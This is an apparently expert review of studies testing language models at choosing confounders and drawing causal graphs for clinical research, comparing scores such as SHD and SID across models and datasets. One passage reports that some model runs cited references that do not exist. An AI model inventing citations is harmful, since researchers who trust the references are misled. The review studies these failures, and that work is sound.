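The researchers judged the diagrams' completeness against a standard score for a patient's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, which they reduced to seven items: age, gender, race, cholesterol, hypertension, smoking and diabetes. Of the 15 diagrams, seven included six of these items and eight included five. None included race.

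Leaving out race could bias the estimate if race affects both who gets a statin and who develops heart disease. Suppose that, in the study's database, Black patients are less likely to get a statin and more likely to have a heart attack for reasons that the other variables don't capture. The analysis would then make statins look more effective than they are. If income, blood pressure and the other variables in the diagram already close every path through race, omitting it doesn't bias this estimate. The analyst can't tell which is the case from a diagram that lacks race. Aziz and Brookhart consider bias likely and are especially worried about research on health disparities.

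Cholesterol, which deserves as much attention as race, was missing from six diagrams, including all three by o1. High cholesterol is a main reason for prescribing a statin, so an analyst who followed any of the six would fail to adjust for an obvious confounder.

The risk score's items predict the disease, so a diagram that lacks one of them has probably left out a cause of the outcome. But a diagram could contain all seven items and still lack other confounders, such as frailty or access to a doctor, or have every arrow pointing the wrong way. Where doctors use the score to decide who needs a statin, its items affect treatment as well as outcome, so it is a better checklist for statins than for most other drugs.

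Seven of the 15 runs gave references for their choices, and four of those seven included at least one that did not exist. In the worst run, four of the ten references were invented. Some other references had a wrong author, year or title but led to a real and relevant article. In one run with a worked example, all ten references were relevant, though two of the citations contained mistakes. A reviewer has to look up every reference, because runs with real references look the same as runs with invented ones.

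### Disagreement among experts

Both studies score models against a list made by people, and such lists differ. For the Coronary Drug Project, the 1980 and 2016 lists include systolic blood pressure during follow-up, but experts removed it in 2024 and added hypertension. A model that calls systolic blood pressure a confounder is marked wrong, even though its answer matches two of the three lists.

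Some of the never-selected variables also look like confounders. Huntington-Klein and Murray put cigarettes per day and insulin use in that group because the trial recorded them for only a sample of the men, but smoking and diabetes are on the experts' lists. Swollen ankles and breathlessness at night are in the group because they were expected side effects of the trial's drugs, but they are also signs of heart failure, which is on all three lists. The models' true specificity was therefore probably better than measured.

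The prompts also gave the models little context. They referred to the drug as "medication X" and omitted that the patients were men who had survived a heart attack. Huntington-Klein and Murray deliberately left the trial unnamed, because most analysts have no published list of confounders for a model to recall. But a real analyst would at least name the drug and the disease.

Huntington-Klein and Murray concede that they cannot prove the experts right where the models disagree with them. But they point out that the models' answers sometimes changed with the order of the answer options, which should not happen if a model had identified a real confounder that the experts had missed. This is a good reply where the answers were unstable, but it leaves open whether the experts or the model were right about variables that a model labelled the same way every time.

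Experts also disagree with one another when they judge causal reasoning. In *Consistency in causal reasoning for large language models*, six specialists in medicine and pharmacy rated models' answers to causal questions about HIV treatment. Their agreement was 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was lowest, at 0.33, for questions about what would have happened to a patient under a different treatment.

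### Colliders and Simpson's paradox

A model could choose the wrong variables to adjust for because it gets the medicine wrong or because it gets the rules of adjustment wrong. Tests that supply the causal structure check only for the second kind of error, and newer models do well on these tests.

*Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (2026) used colliders with two independent causes and measured how much more likely one cause seems when the other is known to be absent. People tend to underestimate this difference, putting it at only about 0.1 in probability. Most models gave a larger difference, and most also avoided the common human mistake of assuming that the two causes tend to occur together.

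*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested more recent models on invented stories with matching data. One type of task asks which variables an analyst must not adjust for. GPT-6 Astra passed 96.1% of the tasks with a right-or-wrong answer, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 81.4% and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 78.7%. Some of these tasks require the model to recognise that the effect cannot be estimated. Each story states what causes what (in one, soil permeability affects both irrigation and erosion). These models can apply the rules to a causal structure they are given, which software such as DAGitty already does.

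In *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested ten models on 15 kinds of problem, including Simpson's paradox and selection bias, each in five versions that gave progressively less help. For Simpson's paradox, they named the confounder in the easiest version and asked whether the paradox was present. In the hardest, they asked only whether the treatment affected the outcome. OpenAI's o4-mini had the best average score, 43%, when it could write code to analyse the data. Its score fell from 57% on the easiest versions to 33% on the hardest with code, and from 61% to 18% without it. GPT-4o graded the answers, and its marks differed from those of three statistics students by an average of 11% of the maximum score.

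Du and colleagues also gave three models data showing that a drink was either good or bad for health, and named the drink either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar". GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash called "HealthPlus" beneficial and "UltraSugar" harmful, regardless of the data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called the drink beneficial in all four combinations of data and name, so each model was right in two of the four cases. Variable names in a health database can mislead in the same way, since "baseline risk score" sounds like a confounder even if it was recorded after treatment.

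### Models as reviewers of study design

Researchers have also asked models to find flaws in finished studies, which is easier in one way because the methods section states what the analysts adjusted for. In *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*, Adam, Agai and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5-mini on 128 observational studies of PFAS, a group of long-lasting industrial chemicals. The model used passages that human reviewers had picked out to rate each study's risk of bias under eight headings, including confounding and selection bias.

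GPT-5-mini agreed with the reviewers on whether the risk was on the low or the high side 91.9% of the time. Rating everything low would have produced 97.5% agreement, because the reviewers put 982 of their 1,007 ratings on the low side. GPT-5-mini agreed on 15 of the 25 ratings on the high side, a sensitivity of 60%. Its specificity was 92%.

It did worst on selection bias, the heading closest to the collider problem, matching the reviewers' exact rating for 28% of studies. On confounding, it gave the same rating in all five repeat runs for only 52% of studies. Gemini 3 showed a similar pattern. GPT-5-mini was generally stricter than the reviewers, often because it treated missing information as a sign of bias.

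The reviewers were sometimes wrong. A subject expert re-examined the 85 ratings where GPT-5-mini and the reviewers disagreed on whether the rating should be low or high. The expert sided with the reviewers in 40 cases, sided with the model in 26, and chose a rating in between in 19. For confounding alone, the expert sided with the reviewers in four of 14 cases and with the model in five. These decisions were not blind, because the expert could see both sets of reasons and knew which came from the model.

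Smaller studies have also found that models differ in what they miss. In *Assessing risk of bias of cohort studies with large language models*, three models judged 30 studies with 81% to 83% accuracy. But on flaws in how the studies selected their populations, Moonshot-v1-128k had a sensitivity of 92% and GPT-4o only 55%. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026), a human reviewer found four errors in how cancer research papers presented their results. GPT-5 found one of these and three others that the reviewer had missed. A model may therefore be useful as an extra reader of an analysis plan, if someone checks its objections.

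### Tests of newer models

Huntington-Klein and Murray offered their code so that others could repeat the test on later models. No one appears to have published a repeat of their test, or of Aziz and Brookhart's, with a 2026 model, so it is unclear whether current models would score as poorly as GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

Related tests suggest that the tendency to answer yes has weakened in the strongest models but persists in others. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) found that models with downloadable weights still proposed too many direct edges on every dataset, and changing the prompt did not reliably fix this. In *Stress-Testing the Robustness of LLM-Based Causal Inference* (2026), GPT-5.2 more often declined to answer when the evidence was ambiguous, and it scored almost perfectly on standard diagrams.

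*CausalNHANES* (Gao, Lin and Hu, 2026) includes 20 scenarios in which the correct answer is that no causal relationship exists. All nine models tested, among them Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, claimed a causal relationship in at least one. Gao and colleagues conclude that the models lack genuine causal reasoning. The result is too weak to support that conclusion, because a model that is right 90% of the time would still have an 88% chance of failing at least one of the 20 scenarios. A specificity of 90% would be a large improvement on that of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was about 30%.

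The closest thing to a repeat is *SurroPilot* (Li and Wei, 2026), which asked four models to choose covariates for an analysis of an HIV trial, ran each model 100 times and compared the choices with an expert list. The trial assigned treatment at random, so none of the variables could confound the treatment itself. The covariates were meant to separate the effect of an early change in immune cell counts from other influences on the outcome.

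GPT-5.4 found 88% of the ten covariates on the expert list, and 57% of the variables it chose were on that list. Choosing every available variable would have found all ten covariates, but only about 43% of the chosen variables would have been on the list. These figures imply that GPT-5.4 chose roughly half of the variables that the experts had left out. Llama 3, a much weaker model, found only 13% of the expert covariates.

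GPT-5.4-nano, a smaller version, matched the expert list about as well as GPT-5.4 did. Li and Wei then ran the full analysis with each model's choices. The analysis identified the same patient subgroups as it did with the experts' choices in 92 of 100 runs with GPT-5.4 and 42 of 100 with GPT-5.4-nano.

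## How far model-drawn graphs differ from clinicians' graphs

A list of confounders concerns one treatment and one outcome, but a graph contains an assumption about every pair of its variables. Researchers usually judge a whole graph by counting its differences from an expert graph, one drawn by specialists in the field. There are several ways to count these differences, and the choice can change which model ranks best.

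### Three counts on a small graph

Suppose the severity of hypertension affects both who gets a drug and who has a stroke, and the drug has no effect on stroke. The expert graph then has two edges, severity → drug and severity → stroke.

The simplest measure is the number of spurious edges, which are edges in the proposed graph that the expert graph lacks. The structural Hamming distance (SHD), which Zečević and colleagues used, is the number of edges that must be added, deleted or reversed to make one graph match another.

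The structural intervention distance (SID) counts wrong conclusions about effects instead of wrong edges. For each ordered pair of variables (six in this example), an imaginary analyst estimates the effect of the first variable on the second, adjusting for the first variable's direct causes in the proposed graph. If the second variable is one of those causes, the analyst concludes that there is no effect. The SID is the number of pairs for which the analyst is wrong.

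| Error in the proposed graph | Spurious edges | SHD | SID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds drug → stroke | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Omits severity → drug | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Reverses severity → drug | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The added edge does no harm because the analyst still adjusts for severity and then finds that the drug has no effect. If the severity → drug edge is missing, the analyst adjusts for nothing and wrongly finds that the drug affects both stroke and severity. Reversing that edge causes the same two errors, and the analyst also wrongly concludes that severity doesn't influence who gets the drug.

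The SID is zero if and only if the proposed graph contains every edge of the expert graph in the right direction, regardless of any extra edges. A graph that joined every pair of variables in the correct causal order would therefore score zero. The SHD instead favours sparse graphs, and a graph with no edges scores only 2 here. The SID also ignores the precision lost by adjusting for unnecessary variables, and it gives every pair of variables equal weight, although a study usually concerns only one pair.

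### Six models and two groups of patients

Mathur, Singh and colleagues (2025) applied all three counts to two real datasets in *LLMs for Causal Reasoning in Medicine?*. The first covered 3,856 women in their first pregnancy, with nine risk factors, such as age, smoking and body mass index (BMI), and four complications, including preeclampsia and preterm birth. The second covered 71 children on extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), life support in which a machine does the work of the heart and lungs. Its eight variables were brain or nerve injury and seven warning signs from the first 24 hours. Doctors on the team drew an expert graph for each group.

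The team tested Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT-4o, LLaMA and OpenBioLLM, which had extra training on medical text. They asked each model about one pair of variables at a time and, separately, for the whole graph. They ran every prompt five times and combined the answers, adding the most frequent edges first and leaving out any that would close a loop. The table shows the results for the whole-graph prompt. The last row gives the range for three algorithms that used only the patient data.

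| Model | Pregnancy: spurious edges | SHD | SID | Life support: spurious edges | SHD | SID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 9 | 17 | 44 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 10 | 21 | 50 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Gemini | 9 | 16 | 38 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 20 | 53 | 6 | 8 | 15 |
| LLaMA | 11 | 26 | 53 | 13 | 14 | 12 |
| OpenBioLLM | 22 | 32 | 54 | 5 | 9 | 19 |
| Data only | 2.3–10.8 | 31.8–33.7 | 80.6–91.9 | 0.1–4.2 | 8.0–9.5 | 14.9–19.2 |

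The 13 variables in the pregnancy graphs make 156 ordered pairs. Claude's graph would lead an analyst into error on about 28% of them, and Gemini's, the best by this measure, on about 24%. The data-only algorithms did much worse, with errors on more than half of the pairs. For the life-support graphs, which have 56 pairs, GPT-4o and OpenBioLLM did about as badly as the algorithms.

Judged only by spurious edges, DeepSeek's and GPT-4o's graphs for the life-support group would rate equally, with six each, but DeepSeek's SID was 0 and GPT-4o's was 15. Judging by the counts, the expert graph had eight edges. DeepSeek drew all eight correctly, while GPT-4o missed or reversed four.

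DeepSeek's result is less useful than a perfect score suggests. Only about 17 of the 71 children had an injury, so adjusting for several unnecessary variables would leave very little data for estimating any effect.

Mathur and colleagues conclude that models do notably better when asked for the whole graph. By SHD this is true for all six models in both groups, but by SID the whole-graph prompt helped only three models in each group. For pregnancy, OpenBioLLM's answers about single pairs had the lowest SID, 35, despite producing 38 spurious edges. Claude's single-pair answers produced only six spurious edges but had the highest SID, 63, because they also left out real causes.

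Asking about one pair at a time also produced many loops. For life support, LLaMA's answers included 46 of the 56 possible edges, and the team had to drop 20 of them.

### Pruning with patient data

Mathur and colleagues then tried to correct the graphs. They ruled out edges that ran backwards in time and deleted others whenever this raised a score. The score is higher for graphs that fit the patient data better and lower for more complex graphs. They repeated the procedure on ten random resamples of the patients and averaged the results.

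For DeepSeek's life-support graph, pruning cut the average number of spurious edges from 6 to 3.2 and the SHD from 6 to 4.8, but raised the SID from 0 to 4.2. After pruning, the SHD exceeded the number of spurious edges by 1.6, which shows that pruning also deleted an average of 1.6 of the eight correct edges. An edge from a real but weak cause may improve the fit by less than the score's penalty for including it. If such an edge runs from a confounder to the treatment, an analyst who uses the pruned graph no longer adjusts for the confounder.

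Pruning helps when the model has drawn edges backwards. If the graph shows an effect of the treatment as a cause of the treatment, the analyst will adjust for that variable unless pruning deletes the edge. Pruning lowered the SID of four of the six whole life-support graphs, including Gemini's, which fell from 10 to 6.5.

Among the pregnancy graphs, pruning improved only OpenBioLLM's, lowering its SID from 54 to 45. For the other five, pruning removed between 0.3 and 1.4 spurious edges on average but raised the SID. Claude's rose from 44 to 49.5.

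Mathur and colleagues suggest that the pregnancy graph was harder to correct because people have written so much about pregnancy. A Google Scholar search gave 2.7 million results for pregnancy complications and 34,000 for injuries on life support. They argue that when a model has little information about a subject, it adds edges between variables that are not associated, and these errors can be detected from the data. On a familiar subject, it repeats claims from good and bad sources about many populations. Some of these claims may be false as causal statements, or untrue of the women in this study, even though the two variables are associated, which makes the errors harder to detect from the data.

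This explanation is plausible, but the two groups being compared also differ in size. The pregnancy group is 54 times larger, and in a larger sample a weak association is more likely to improve the fit enough to keep its edge. To separate the two explanations, the team could have pruned the pregnancy graphs using random samples of 71 women.

Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, also found that pruning did harm. When they deleted half the edges from a graph of COVID-19 in the lungs, the share of correct edges it contained fell from 80% to 25%. But by their description, they deleted the edges with the lowest p-values first, which are the ones the data support most strongly, so the experiment is weak evidence against pruning.

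### Edges that survived

Mathur and colleagues examined the edges left in Gemini's graphs. In the pregnancy graph, polycystic ovary syndrome (PCOS), a hormonal disorder, still had a direct edge to preeclampsia. The expert graph lacks this edge and instead shows PCOS affecting BMI, which affects preeclampsia. Gemini's graph had the edge from BMI to preeclampsia but not the one from PCOS to BMI. They therefore consider the direct edge from PCOS to preeclampsia a possible oversimplification of the longer path.

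The missing edge cannot fully explain why PCOS → preeclampsia stayed in the graph. Gemini's graph already had BMI as a cause of preeclampsia, so PCOS would improve the fit only if it helped predict preeclampsia among women in the same BMI group. PCOS may have a direct effect on preeclampsia. Or the data may have been too coarse, because they put every woman with a BMI above 25 in one group, and women with PCOS may be heavier than the others in that group.

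For some analyses, the missing edge from PCOS to BMI matters more than the remaining edge from PCOS to preeclampsia. A researcher who used this graph to estimate the effect of BMI on preeclampsia would not adjust for PCOS, because the graph shows it as a cause of the outcome alone. If PCOS does affect BMI, the analysis would leave out a confounder.

Gemini's graph also gave high blood pressure at the start of pregnancy four causes that the experts had not drawn: race, family history of hypertension, BMI and PCOS. In the life-support graph, three extra causes of injury remained. Mathur and colleagues think two of them, low blood pressure and a large change in carbon dioxide, may be genuine, because the graph already contained the indirect paths from each to injury. They are more doubtful about the third, heavy use of drugs that support the circulation, because these drugs are linked to injury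 through low blood pressure and Gemini's graph lacked that path.

In an earlier study of the same children, *LLM-guided Causal Bayesian Network construction for pediatric patients on ECMO*, Mathur, Singh and colleagues pooled the graphs of four models, pruned the result and then let the algorithm add edges from the data. It added the edge from carbon dioxide to injury, which the doctors had left out of their own graph. They agreed in retrospect that the literature may support it.

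### GPT-5.2 on the pregnancy data

Several of the same researchers returned to the pregnancy data with a newer model in *Causal Modeling of Adverse Pregnancy Outcomes via Adaptive LLM Proposals* (Komarasamy, Mathur and colleagues, 2026). They tested GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.3 70B, and this time told the models which edges the order of events ruled out. The expert graph had 31 edges, so a graph with no edges would have an SHD of 31.

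| Method | SHD | SID |
|---|---|---|
| FCI, a data-only algorithm | 32 | 79 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, one prompt | 26.8 | 47.4 |
| GPT-5.2, one prompt | 29.2 | 8.8 |
| GPT-5.2, then edited to fit the data | 27.4 | 21.0 |
| GPT-5.2 with CLARA | 28.4 | 0.0 |

By SHD, all five methods look almost as bad as a blank graph. By SID, GPT-5.2 did far better than FCI, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o, which had an SID of 53 in the 2025 study. The comparison with GPT-4o is unequal because GPT-5.2 had a list of forbidden edges, but Llama 3.3 had the same list and still scored 47.4. Editing the graph to fit the data was again harmful and more than doubled GPT-5.2's SID.

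Part of the improvement comes from drawing more edges. GPT-4o's graph had 25 edges, whereas GPT-5.2's had nearly all 31 expert edges and about 29 others. A graph that connects most pairs of variables, with edges pointing from earlier events to later ones, will have a low SID even if it reflects little other medical knowledge.

The same caution applies to CLARA, the method that Komarasamy and colleagues propose. In each round, GPT-5.2 generates several graphs, an algorithm scores them against the data, and the best ones go into the next prompt as examples. After five rounds, CLARA merges the seven best graphs. The merged graph contained all 31 expert edges and 30 others, so it connected 61 of the 78 possible pairs of variables.

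Komarasamy and colleagues showed an obstetric expert the 30 extra edges, along with a statistic for how well the data supported each one. The expert rated 26 as established and the other four as plausible. The 26 included PCOS → preeclampsia, which had counted as spurious in 2025.

If these ratings are right, the expert graph lacked almost half of the real edges, and every SID in both studies compares a graph with an incomplete reference. But the expert may have been too generous, because people tend to accept a plausible suggestion from a machine, and the list contained no deliberately false edges to test for this. "Established" may also mean only that one condition is known to lead to the other, directly or indirectly. Komarasamy and colleagues cite a threefold risk of preeclampsia in women with PCOS, but this figure does not separate a direct effect from one that acts through BMI.

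### Sleep, therapy sessions and shortcuts

Other clinical comparisons use looser standards. In *CAN LLMs Assist Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Causal Modeling?*, Shaposhnyk, Zahorska and Yanushkevich (2025) used GPT-4o and Claude, one to propose edges for a dataset on sleep and health and the other to check them. The second model confirmed 10 of the 12 edges.

Shaposhnyk and colleagues then compared the LLM graph with one by human experts and one by an algorithm, using entropy, a measure of how uncertain a graph's predictions are. The LLM graph had the lowest average entropy, 1.42 against 1.48 for each of the others, which they took as a sign of quality. However, entropy is a poor test of causal direction, which the data alone often cannot determine.

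Their other check, a test of whether each edge was statistically significant, has the same weakness. The edge between heart rate and stress passed the test in both graphs, even though it runs from heart rate to stress in the LLM graph and from stress to heart rate in the algorithm's graph. The models' output had included both directions, and the researchers chose the direction themselves.

*InsightFlow* (2026) compared an LLM's graphs of 46 therapy sessions with clinicians' graphs. In one group of sessions, the model's graphs had similarities of 0.40 and 0.46 to those of two clinicians, whose graphs had a similarity of 0.37 to each other. But the model's graphs were more densely connected. Where a clinician drew a chain from A to B to C, the model often added a direct edge from A to C.

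Shortcuts were also the most common mistake in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, as a share of the pairs where each mistake could occur. Its 12 models, from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Phi families, classified every ordered pair of variables in six published graphs. They marked a direct effect for 40.0% of pairs in which the effect is only indirect, 36.0% of pairs in which the effect runs the other way, and 28.2% of all other pairs without an edge. The models reported confidence of 80% or higher for more than 80% of the shortcuts and reversals.

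If the rest of the graph is right, a shortcut does not bias an estimate of the total effect, but it would mislead a researcher who wanted to know how much of that effect goes through a mediator. A reversal can bias the estimate of the total effect too.

### Signs and sizes of effects

Even when the graph is right, a model may give the wrong sign or size for an effect. Yamaoka and colleagues came closest to testing this when they had models supply coefficients for finished diagrams. Only one of their seven diagrams concerned a disease, cachexia, which is severe muscle loss in people with cancer.

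One of their scores is the number of variables for which a model correctly ranked the effects of all direct causes, from most negative to most positive. On the cachexia diagram, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 1.00, GPT-5.4 0.64, Llama 3.3 70B 0.44 and Llama 3.1 8B zero. Gemini averaged 1.44 with a different prompt, so the maximum possible score was at least two.

This score does not measure how often the models got the sign right. A model that output −0.8 and 0.5 for true effects of 2 and 3 would get full marks because it put them in the right order. GPT-5.4 ran with reasoning off, so the result may understate what it can do.

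Yamaoka and colleagues also added false edges to a diagram of consumer spending, one at a time. Gemini's ranking score fell each time, from 7.52 to between 6.20 and 7.32. GPT-5.4's fell in three of the four cases, but its estimates of the relative sizes of effects came closer to the truth in all four. A false edge can therefore change a model's estimates for other edges, and sometimes improves them.

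### Benchmark graphs in the training data

Many tests of LLMs use published graphs that have been on the internet for years. A model may have seen the answers during training, in which case its score is weak evidence of how well it would do on a new study.

Srivastava and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 had memorized benchmark graphs. Given only a benchmark's name, it listed every variable in three of six graphs, which is hard to explain without memorization. Given the variables as well, it reproduced every edge of the three smallest graphs. The second result is weaker evidence of memorization, because a model can infer some edges, such as smoking causing lung cancer, from general medical knowledge.

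The researchers then collected graphs that experts had published after the models' training data ended. They scored answers by F1, which combines the share of proposed edges that are correct with the share of true edges found. A perfect graph scores 1. The best LLM method scored 0.93 on Asia, a well-known teaching example about lung disease, but only about 0.55 on a new Alzheimer's graph and 0.60 on the graph of COVID-19 in the lungs. On a larger COVID-19 graph with 63 variables, it scored 0.05.

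Memory probably explains only part of the gap. The Asia graph is simple and consists of well-known facts, while the five experts behind the Alzheimer's graph disagreed substantially, and an edge needed support from only two of them to be included. A specialist who had never seen either graph would presumably also do better on Asia.

The errors on the new graphs were different too. For COVID-19 in the lungs, when the model was asked about the effects of one variable at a time, 90% of the edges it proposed were correct, but it found only 45% of the true ones. When Srivastava and colleagues asked about single pairs instead, only 26% of the proposed edges were correct. The prompt therefore partly determines whether a model draws too many edges or too few.

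Checks from 2026 suggest that models remember the Asia network in particular. In *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026), GPT-5-nano recited Asia almost perfectly but recalled little or nothing of other networks, and returned an empty list for Alarm, a patient-monitoring network. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* tested its 12 models on all six of its graphs and found signs of familiarity in five cases, all involving Asia. *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.5 to rate how recognisable each benchmark was. The ratings did not predict where combining an LLM with data helped most, but they are only a model's opinions.

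Mathur and colleagues published their experts' graphs in December 2025, so GPT-5.2, a model from the same year, is unlikely to have learned the pregnancy graph from their paper. No comparison with a clinician's graph appears to include a model newer than GPT-5.2.

Models can also score badly on graphs that are old and public. None of the 12 models showed any sign of familiarity with Hepar2, a published network about liver disease. The larger models found 59% of its edges, but only about one in twelve of the edges they proposed was correct.

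## Questioning the model so that its errors show

An analyst with a new research question has no expert graph to check a model's answers against. But the analyst can choose what to ask the model so that some wrong answers contradict each other or the dates in the study. The analyst can then find these errors before anyone looks at patient data.

### Direct and indirect effects

Asking whether one variable causes another, one pair at a time, can turn indirect effects into false edges. If smoking causes respiratory disease only by damaging the lungs, even a perfect expert will answer yes for all three pairs of variables, although the true diagram has only two edges.

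Whether an effect is direct depends on which other variables the diagram contains. In a study that did not record lung damage, an arrow from smoking to respiratory disease would be right. If the question names only those two variables, the expert doesn't know whether the study recorded lung damage, and so can't tell whether the arrow is right.

Vashishtha and colleagues calculate how many false edges a perfect expert would add in this way. For each variable, the expert would add one false edge to every variable it affects only indirectly. In a chain of ten variables, the expert would add 36 false edges to the nine true ones. In a standard cancer diagram, pollution and smoking cause cancer, which causes breathlessness and a positive X-ray. Here the expert would add four false edges to the four true ones, giving an SHD of 4, the same as for a graph with no edges.

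### Why a causal order is enough

The same expert's answers would never put an effect before its cause, so Vashishtha and colleagues use the answers only to find a causal order.

If no confounder is missing, the variables that come before the treatment in a correct causal order together satisfy both parts of the backdoor criterion. None of them can be an effect of the treatment. Adjusting for them also blocks every backdoor path, because each of these paths enters the treatment through one of the treatment's direct causes, which all come earlier in the order.

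Vashishtha and colleagues score an order by the number of true edges it reverses. In the cancer diagram, they changed up to four edges but kept the order, and the estimated effects stayed correct. When they held the SHD at 2, an order that reversed one true edge gave an error of 0.25 in the estimated effect, and an order that reversed two gave 0.50.

### The triplet method

A language model's answers about pairs often form loops, and then no order exists. Vashishtha and colleagues try to avoid this by asking about three variables at a time:

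1. The analyst lists every possible group of three variables.
2. The model draws a diagram without loops for each group, after seeing worked examples.
3. Each group counts as one vote on each of its pairs, for an arrow one way, an arrow the other way or no arrow. The majority wins, and a stronger model breaks ties.
4. If the combined graph still has loops, software deletes edges on which the votes were most divided. The analyst then reads off the order.

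For 12 variables, the median in Tennant and colleagues' review, asking about every group of three takes 220 questions, compared with 66 for every pair, and gives ten votes on each pair. On two 11-variable diagrams, asking about four variables at a time took twice as many questions as asking about three and did not improve the order of the variables.

Voting does not stop indirect effects from appearing as direct edges. Of the ten groups that contain both smoking and respiratory disease, only one also contains lung damage. Even a perfect expert would draw a false direct edge from smoking to respiratory disease in the other nine, so that edge would win the vote. The method is useful for ordering the variables but not for deciding which edges are direct.

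Vashishtha and colleagues also offer a proof that banning loops makes an error about any one pair less likely, even before voting. The proof averages over all 25 diagrams of three variables, but where the ban rules nothing out, it counts several diagrams as one. By the published formula, an expert who is wrong about 20% of pairs would be wrong about 10% with triplets. Correcting the count raises this to 21%, because an earlier mistake can rule out the right answer. The case for triplets therefore rests on voting and the experiments.

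### Results with models and people

The table shows results for GPT-3.5 on four medical diagrams, with GPT-4 breaking ties. The last column gives the number of true edges that the triplet order reversed.

| Diagram | True edges | SHD, basic pair questions | SHD, triplets | Edges reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congenital heart disease | 25 | 177 | 28 | 1 |
| Neuropathic pain | 25 | 212 | 24 | 3 |
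| COVID-19 in the lungs | 20 | 41 | 30 | 0 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 19 | 42 | 28 | 4 |

In the first two rows, most of the improvement came from deleting edges to remove loops. Before this step, the triplet graphs had SHDs of 138 and 151. Graphs from pair questions with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning had SHDs of 138 and 64 without any deletion. A graph with no edges would have an SHD of 25 on either diagram.

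The deletions also left 10 of the 20 heart-disease variables and 13 of the 22 pain variables with no edges. Vashishtha and colleagues consider this better than a wrong order, since it shows where the model was uncertain. But if the treatment is one of those variables, the analyst still doesn't know what to adjust for.

The COVID-19 and Alzheimer's results are more convincing because the method left every variable connected. Srivastava and colleagues also found almost no sign that models had memorised these two diagrams. GPT-4's answers about pairs contained loops on both diagrams, so they gave no order for the variables. With the improved pair questions, GPT-3.5 reversed none of the COVID-19 edges and six of the Alzheimer's edges, which was nearly as good as its result with triplets. Both models are now several generations old, and newer ones may produce fewer loops.

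Vashishtha and colleagues report that two small models, Phi-3 and Llama 3 8B, did better with triplets than GPT-4 did with pairs. But on the heart-disease diagram, Phi-3's order reversed 17 of the 25 edges and Llama 3 8B's reversed 12. A random order would reverse 12.5 on average, so an order can be free of loops and still contain no useful information.

The researchers also tried both methods on 15 people with undergraduate-level training in science or engineering but none in causality. Three people annotated each of four small diagrams with each method, and nobody saw the same diagram twice. Pair questions produced loops in two of the four diagrams, and triplets produced none. The average SHD was lower with triplets on every diagram, falling from 4.67 to 1.67 in the best case and from 11.67 to 11.33 in the worst. The comparison favoured triplets because the researchers used the true diagram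 to settle ties. It is also weak evidence about clinicians, who would know the subject.

### When a confounder is missing from the list

Clinical databases seldom contain every confounder. They record prescriptions and diagnoses, but often omit how frail a patient looked or why a doctor decided against a drug.

If the list is incomplete, adjusting according to a correct order can give a worse estimate than not adjusting at all. In the invented example, if nobody recorded severity, an analyst who followed the order would adjust for doctors' prescribing habits, and bias amplification would hide the drug's whole effect.

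Vashishtha and colleagues reply that medical researchers commonly adjust for all pre-treatment variables anyway. They cite a guide in which Sauer and colleagues argue that pre-treatment colliders are probably rarer than ordinary confounders and that adjusting for too much is usually safer than adjusting for too little. Sauer and colleagues also acknowledge that adjusting for variables that affect only the treatment has amplified bias in practice.

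VanderWeele and Shpitser propose a narrower rule, which is to adjust for pre-treatment variables that cause the treatment, the outcome or both. This would exclude blood group but still include prescribing habits. To find variables like prescribing habits, the analyst has to ask whether each earlier variable affects the outcome by any route other than the treatment. The analyst also has to ask what influenced the treatment decision but is missing from the list, because questions about the listed variables can't reveal a missing one.

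### Defining and dating the variables

Many errors in an edge's direction arise because one variable name covers measurements taken at two different times. The analyst can, for example, replace "blood pressure" with two variables, "last reading before the first prescription" and "reading six months after the first prescription".

Giving the model more information about each variable generally seems to help. In *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Causal Discovery in Cerebral Palsy*, Batool, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash to draw two graphs about how children with cerebral palsy walk. Adding this information raised every model's F1 score on both graphs. DeepSeek's score rose from 0.458 to 0.548 on one graph and from 0.590 to 0.714 on the other.

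Once the variables have dates, the analyst can forbid every edge from a later variable to an earlier one without asking the model. If 12 variables fall into three periods of four, this rule excludes 48 of the 132 possible directed edges. In the invented example, it would prevent two of the three critical errors, because neither later blood pressure nor admissions during follow-up could affect the dose. It would not restore the missing edge from severity to dose.

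A condition may begin before the date it is recorded. A cancer that doctors diagnose a month after prescribing a painkiller may have caused the pain. Forbidding the edge from cancer to painkiller would then remove a real cause of treatment.

Dates also leave many decisions to the model, which is why GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.3 could differ so much on the pregnancy data despite having the same list of forbidden edges.

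### Repeating and rewording the question

A single answer can hide how uncertain a model is. GPT-4o split its ten answers almost evenly for 23% of the variables in the Coronary Drug Project test.

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Causal Discovery* (2026) asks a model which directions a diagram must contain and which it must not. It repeats the request and keeps only the directions that come up most consistently.

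Repeating a question in the same wording cannot reveal an error that the wording causes. *CauTion* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore asks about each direction twice, naming A first and then B first, and discards the answers if they disagree. It also asks separately whether an effect exists and which way it runs, since a model may answer one correctly but not the other. CauTion also uses study data, so its overall accuracy is weak evidence that asking twice helps.

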